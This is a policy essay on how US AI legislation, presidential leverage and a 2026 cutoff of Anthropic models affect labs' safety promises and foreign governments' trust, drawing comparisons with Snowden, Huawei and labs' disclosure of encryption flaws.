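All three would fix CAISI's biggest weakness, which is that a lab can avoid evaluation by declining to cooperate. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act could also ease the competitive pressure that labs blamed when they weakened their promises to pause, since the same limits could bind their American rivals.

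None of the bills would make the regulator independent of the president, because the president can fire the commerce secretary at will. Private testers might help by creating a record that a secretary would find awkward to ignore, though the labs might have more influence over them than over government employees. If the evaluators had to publish a summary of every test, a secretary who approved a friend's dangerous model would at least have to explain the decision.

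The power to block models could also make some safety promises harder to keep. In Platformer, critics of licensing said they feared the administration might block models it considered "woke" or demand favors in exchange for approval. If officials had had this power during the February dispute, for example, they could have held up Anthropic's next model until the company let the military use Claude for surveillance.

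In the first section's invented example, *p* was 0.5 and the executive's punishment, *E*, was 10. Breaking the promise cost the lab 120 and keeping it cost 110, so the lab kept it. Suppose a licensing law raised *p* to 0.7 but also let a hostile president raise *E* to 50. Breaking the promise would then cost 144 (0.7 × 120 for the penalty, plus 60 for the lab's reputation), and keeping it would cost 150 (the forgone gain of 100, plus 50 for the president's punishment), so the lab would break it. If the president couldn't direct the regulator, *E* might stay at 10. Keeping the promise would then cost only 110, and the lab would keep it.

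The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act seem aware of this danger. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and describes the emergency power as targeted at serious and immediate dangers. But the commerce secretary would get that power almost at once, while most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in March 2027, the secretary could start halting models about a year and a half before most of the testing rules took effect in September 2028, four months before Trump's term ends.

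Trump could also veto any of the bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer so far. Smith expects the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule depends less on the president than any other part of the act. It would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against other people. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer without asking the commerce secretary to act, and a friendly administration couldn't waive the claim. However, the hospital could sue only after it had been harmed.

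## What happens to the trust of foreign governments

Congress and the commerce secretary can restrain an American lab, but neither answers to a foreign government. A German ministry that uses Claude or ChatGPT has to trust both the lab and the U.S. government.

The ministry might worry that Washington will cut off access to the model regardless of what the lab wants, as it did with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June 2026. It might also worry that a lab close to Washington will change its models, its handling of data or its disclosures to please officials there. Suppose a lab finds a flaw in software that European hospitals use, and American spies want to exploit it before anyone fixes it. If the lab depends on the president's goodwill, it might wait six months before telling the hospitals.

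Favor-seeking can make foreign governments fear that a lab will be compliant, but it doesn't cause their fear of a cutoff. Officials can cut off a lab that has never given them anything, and in June they cut off the lab they liked least. Being in favor with officials might even make a cutoff less likely. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the EU was still asking for Mythos on July 1 but already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. This is weak evidence, because officials had also just made OpenAI hold back its newest model.

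If favor does work this way, a foreign government has to choose between two risks. To use invented numbers, suppose a cutoff would cost a ministry 200 and a concealed flaw would cost it 100:

| | Chance of a cutoff | Chance of a concealed flaw | Expected cost | Expected cost with a backup supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that keeps its distance from Washington | 20% | 5% | 45 | 15 |
| Lab that courts Washington | 10% | 15% | 35 | 20 |

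The ministry should choose the lab that seeks Washington's favor if it has no backup supplier, but the other lab if a backup would reduce the loss from a cutoff to 50. Governments with few alternatives may therefore tolerate a lab's compliance with Washington, and object to it more once they have other suppliers.

### Doubts before June

European distrust predates the cutoff. The EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) wrote that digital trust between Europe and the United States was already fragile before Trump's second term. Under the heading "Buying influence", EUISS (2025) charted technology donors who gave $1 million or more to the main committees in the 2024 presidential campaign. The chart includes many donors to Kamala Harris, so it is better evidence that the industry gives to both parties than that it had sided with Trump.

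IPS Journal's *The Big Tech playbook* argues that companies that entangle themselves with the administration become parties to its disputes, and that trading partners then look for other suppliers. But the administration also gave Europeans reasons for distrust that had nothing to do with how companies behaved. According to GMF's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*, American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court restricted their use of credit cards, email and even Amazon Prime. The law required the companies providing these services to comply, and it would have required the same of a company that had never courted Trump.

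The American AI Exports Program ties AI labs' foreign sales more closely to political favor. Between April and June 2026, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose complete export packages, from chips to AI models, and received 78 applications. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that the selected groups can get financing, preferential export licenses and help from American officials in winning contracts abroad. A lab that wants those benefits has a reason to please the department. A foreign buyer who meets the lab's sales team alongside an American official may reasonably wonder whom the lab would side with in a dispute.

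### How allies reacted to the cutoff

The government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain's intelligence sharing with the United States and its respected AI testing institute did not help. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warns that repeated cutoffs would leave British companies that build products on American models a step behind their competitors.

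Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said Europe and Canada could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position" (Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026)).

President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order a "wake-up call" and "strictly nationalist". Bruno Retailleau, a candidate to succeed him, said that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use its frontier model to look for security flaws, and the work stopped at once.

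Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She said Europe and the United States had to be strong partners in AI, and that both had an interest in people and businesses using the best models safely, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish report. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that he wanted trusted partners to help set the controls rather than have Washington impose them.

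These leaders were complaining about the US government's power. None of them accused Anthropic of acting on the president's orders, which would have been an unlikely charge while the company was suing the Pentagon. The cutoff is therefore good evidence that allies fear losing access, but it is almost no evidence of how they regard labs that seek Trump's favor.

### Trusted partners

The G7 summit opened in France three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegates talked with American representatives, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomats on the talks and reports that no European bank had received Mythos even before the order. A bank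 in Frankfurt was therefore exposed to attacks from anyone with a similar model, but lacked the tool that some American companies were using to find their own weaknesses.

The summit ended with a joint promise of closer cooperation on AI but no exemption. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, noted that the labs were in an awkward position there, because their leaders had come to ask democratic governments for global rules while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping the rules.

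The EU made another attempt later in June, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. France had been the main obstacle. It had called the plan an attempt to "colonize" Europe, according to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*, and wanted to know whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls.

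France dropped its objections after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip equipment. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, traveled to Washington to sign the declaration and asked mainly for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), a commentary published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that he did not get even an informal promise.

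A guarantee might not have been worth much anyway. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access even after it lifted the June controls. North and Weingast's reasoning about English kings implies that a promise Washington could cancel on its own would have reassured Europeans only as long as Washington had a reason to keep it. Still, the refusal was informative, because officials could have made a vague promise with almost no downside but preferred to keep their freedom to act.

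### What governments then did

Governments acted less dramatically than they spoke, and had started on much of it before June 12:

| Action | Timing |
|---|---|
| The European Commission proposed a Tech Sovereignty Package, including new laws on chips and on cloud and AI development | June 3, before the cutoff |
| Canada announced a plan to help "middle powers" develop an alternative to the big AI companies | Early June, before the cutoff |
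| France began requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French system | Already under way by June 17 |
| Germany's armed forces rejected contracts with the American data company Palantir; French and German intelligence agencies chose European partners | Reported on June 19, without dates |
| The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica | Reported in June; the EU signed after the cutoff |
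| The EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity | By July 1 |
| The EU and Canada worked on a partnership agreement that would strengthen their bargaining position | By October |

The details of the Commission's package and the list of new Pax Silica members come from SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

The cutoff can't have caused the first two actions, and it probably didn't cause the third. The Palantir decision concerned a different company, and The News International attributes it to worries about control of data. Two of the actions that clearly followed the cutoff brought Europe closer to Washington. An executive at the Canadian lab Cohere, which sells itself as an alternative to the American labs, summarized the attitude for Axios by saying that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build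 around what we can't".

Europeans were divided over their reliance on American companies long before the cutoff. The Atlantic Council's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026), published in February, describes a debate that was until recently evenly split between experts who wanted to break away from those companies and others, including most EU governments, who pointed out that Europe lacked alternatives. An 18-day cutoff would not have created a European frontier lab. A better test of whether the cutoff changed anything would be to compare public contracts from the year before June 2026 with those from the year after, and see whether American labs lost business they would otherwise have won.

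### Whether the fear is overblown

Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are exaggerated. In his view, U.S. officials reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool they had. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without making the country's most profitable companies stop selling.

The evidence on motive supports him. The order ended up shutting out American users too, and nobody has shown that officials were trying to extract anything from Europe. But a ministry that loses its model for 18 days is just as badly off if Washington meant no harm. Carelessness may even be harder to plan for than coercion, since an ally can try to avoid provoking a threat but can't prevent an American company from finding a jailbreak.

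The speed of the shutdown was also new. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* reports that in an earlier debate about American cloud services, some people suggested the services would keep running for at least six months after Washington ordered a shutdown, leaving time for diplomacy. In June, Anthropic shut off its models within five hours of receiving the letter.

Reiners criticizes the administration's conduct afterward, arguing that it wants allies to rely on American technology while reserving the right to exploit their reliance. He recommends that it guarantee access and warns that buyers will otherwise look elsewhere. The administration accepted that reasoning about China in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia's chips partly to keep Huawei from taking the market.

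The State Department takes a harder line. Görgen (2026) reports in *How Trump’s Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a February 18 cable telling American diplomats to oppose other countries' data sovereignty rules. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, gives the fullest defense of that position in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He also appears among the technology donors in the EUISS chart.

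Helberg accuses the United Nations of urging every country to own its computers, data and models. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national champion that duplicates the other thirty-nine, in markets too small to support any of them. By the time they have copied the latest American model, he argues, American companies will have built a better one. He says countries should instead buy the shared technology and put their effort into what they can add to it.

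Helberg is probably right about the cost. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, and forty mediocre copies would be a poor use of public money. His main historical example supports him less well. He writes that when the United States had no company that could build the core equipment for 5G networks, it bought the equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on software. Americans could do that safely because they did not expect Sweden or Finland to cut them off. Helberg assumes that other countries can trust the United States in the same way, but he never mentions the June order, which called that trust into question.

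### Snowden's effect on American companies

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting data from American technology companies. Two months later Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation forecast that the disclosures would cost American cloud providers between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. The lower figure assumed that they would lose 10 percent of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher one assumed 20 percent.

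Castro based those assumptions on little besides a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10 percent said they had canceled a project with an American provider, and 56 percent said they were less likely to use one. They answered within weeks of the leak, when they were angriest, and saying they were less likely to use an American provider did not commit them to anything.

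Some customers did leave. In 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, citing the surveillance. Cisco, which makes network equipment, reported in November 2013 that orders had fallen 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia from a year earlier. But its orders were down across emerging markets, where economies were slowing, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to Snowden's disclosures.

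Over the longer term, most customers seem to have stayed with American providers. European providers' share of their own cloud market roughly halved between 2017 and 2022, to about 15 percent, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. American companies might have grown faster without Snowden's disclosures, but distrust did not stop Europeans from buying the better product.

AI labs shouldn't take too much comfort from this. Moving a ministry's databases to another cloud can take years, but switching a chatbot to another model may take weeks if a good alternative exists. The NSA also obtained the data mostly through legal orders that companies had to obey. The reaction to Snowden's leak is therefore a very rough measure of how customers respond when they learn that a government can force its companies to cooperate, and nobody has measured how they respond when they suspect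 a company of cooperating voluntarily.

### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, lost far more. Britain had tried to manage the risk by testing the company's products, starting in 2010, at a center near Oxford that Huawei funded and British intelligence oversaw. In 2019 the center's oversight board reported serious engineering defects and could offer only limited assurance, but British officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

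In July 2020, after a decade of inspecting Huawei's equipment, Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by 2027. The government put the cost at up to £2 billion. New American sanctions had just forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British testers said they could no longer vouch for equipment made with the new chips. The inspections therefore did not protect Huawei's relationship with Britain from a decision made in the United States.

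Huawei's revenue fell by 28.6 percent in 2021, after sanctions had cut off the chips for its phones and it had sold one of its phone brands, so the fall isn't a measure of distrust either.

The EU has since gone further with its Cybersecurity Act 2, which restricts Huawei, its rival ZTE and other Chinese suppliers across 18 sectors, according to the business school IMD. The case against them rests largely on a 2017 Chinese law that supporters of the ban read as requiring companies to help the intelligence services. Chinese officials and the law firm Clifford Chance argue that the law does not authorize secret access to equipment. Governments excluded Huawei without settling that argument because they were concerned with whether the company could refuse an order from Beijing.

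American labs are in a better position than Huawei. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon and won part of its case in court, which is hard to imagine Huawei doing in China. The refusal may therefore have given foreign customers, as well as Americans, some reason to trust it, though its contract restriction on surveillance protected only Americans. A lab that wins the president's favor by giving way has less evidence that it will stand up to the government. But European networks could replace Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia, while Europe has no equally strong substitute for the leading American labs, so foreign governments may keep buying from labs they don't trust.

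### Testing, European law and local copies

A foreign government could test the models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had succeeded more often, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Results like these let British officials judge the danger without relying on the lab or on Washington.

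Testers could look for political influence too. They might ask a model 1,000 questions about trade disputes involving the United States, with the countries' positions swapped in half of them, and repeat the test after each update. If the answers began to favor the United States, the lab would have to explain why. But such tests can't show where a lab sends its customers' data or whether it is keeping a discovery to itself.

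The institute also depends on permission from the labs and the American government. Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that mention cooperation with the institute but are not legally binding. The June order covered everyone abroad, so even a British government tester would have needed an American license. A direct agreement with a lab can make a foreign government less dependent on the lab's word, but it can't override the Commerce Department.

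European law gives officials more power over a lab that wants to stay in the European market. The AI Office can demand documents that might show why a lab changed a model. Complying with Europe's rules while the administration is attacking them is also a useful signal, because the lab risks annoying Washington. A favored lab that helped Washington weaken those rules would send the opposite signal. The Commission's spokesman told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", but the EU was asking for access to Mythos at the same time, and a government that badly wants a product may hesitate to fine its maker.

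Open-weight models solve the problem of access most completely. Once a ministry runs a downloaded model on its own computers, Washington can't take it back, and the developer never sees what officials type. Reiners expects Europeans to be tempted by Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi for this reason. He considers them comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run, although the strongest American models remain some months ahead.

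Running a model locally doesn't remove whatever its developer trained into it, and a European ministry might have as much reason to worry about Beijing's influence as about Washington's. Local use also weakens several kinds of safety commitment. If a developer discovers that its model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can't withdraw copies already downloaded or make users keep the safeguards. A foreign government that insists on downloadable models gains independence partly by giving up protections that it might want the lab to maintain.

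A lab could instead install a closed model inside a foreign government's own data center, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon. The lab couldn't switch the model off during a dispute, though the government would stop getting updates. But the lab would need Washington's permission if export controls covered the model, and it would have to trust the government to protect the weights from theft. A lab on good terms with the Commerce Department might get that permission more easily, so its favor in Washington would again be useful to foreign customers.

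### Who heard about the encryption flaws

The fear that labs will adjust their disclosures was tested in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Every government uses such cryptography and so had an interest in knowing about the weaknesses.

The labs told the American government first. On December 2 the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Robinson (2026) noted in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed* that the agencies named no company. The labs identified themselves three days later in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They wrote that they had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". They mentioned no other government,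 and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

The National Cyber Security Centre said on December 3 that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the center's chief technology officer confirmed the discovery was new and valid, but said questions about who had made it were "for NSA". *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that the risk was serious but not imminent.

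EU countries seem to have known less. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), citing Politico, reports that they worried Washington was not giving them complete information, and that their officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable facts. Governments' knowledge apparently depended more on their intelligence ties with the United States than on how much they had to lose.

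The labs had good reasons for telling so few people. A weakness in widely used cryptography is valuable to criminals and spies, and the risk of a leak rises with every agency that hears of it. The NSA also has the expertise to check such a finding. In July, when Anthropic's models found weaknesses that did not affect any system in use, the company described them publicly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The December findings were more dangerous, which is enough to explain why the labs were more secretive about them.

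Favor-seeking poorly explains how the labs handled their findings, since OpenAI and Anthropic handled them in the same way even though OpenAI was friendly with the administration and Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Both still have a reason to keep the government happy, because they need its cooperation to release their next models. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime" and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A lab under such a regime might consult officials closely even if it had never sought their favor.

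Foreign governments also have an older reason to be uneasy about the NSA's role. In 2013, news reports based on Snowden's documents said the agency had worked to weaken commercial encryption, and the American standards institute then advised against using one of its own approved methods. In December 2026, the NSA and the labs were urging everyone to move quickly to newer standards from the same institute, because of evidence that most governments could not see. The new standards deserve more trust than that history suggests, since the institute chose them through an open international competition and cryptographers everywhere can try to break them. It is harder for outsiders to check the labs' statement that the weaknesses do not affect the new standards.

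Labs could reduce this problem by promising in advance which governments they will tell about serious findings. For instance, a lab might commit to notifying the cyber agencies of a fixed list of countries within 30 days of confirming a serious flaw in cryptography they all use. An agency on the list that wasn't told in time would know, once the flaw became public, that the lab had broken its promise. But if the US government classified the finding or threatened the lab's next release, the lab would have to either break its promise or risk being punished by US officials for keeping it.
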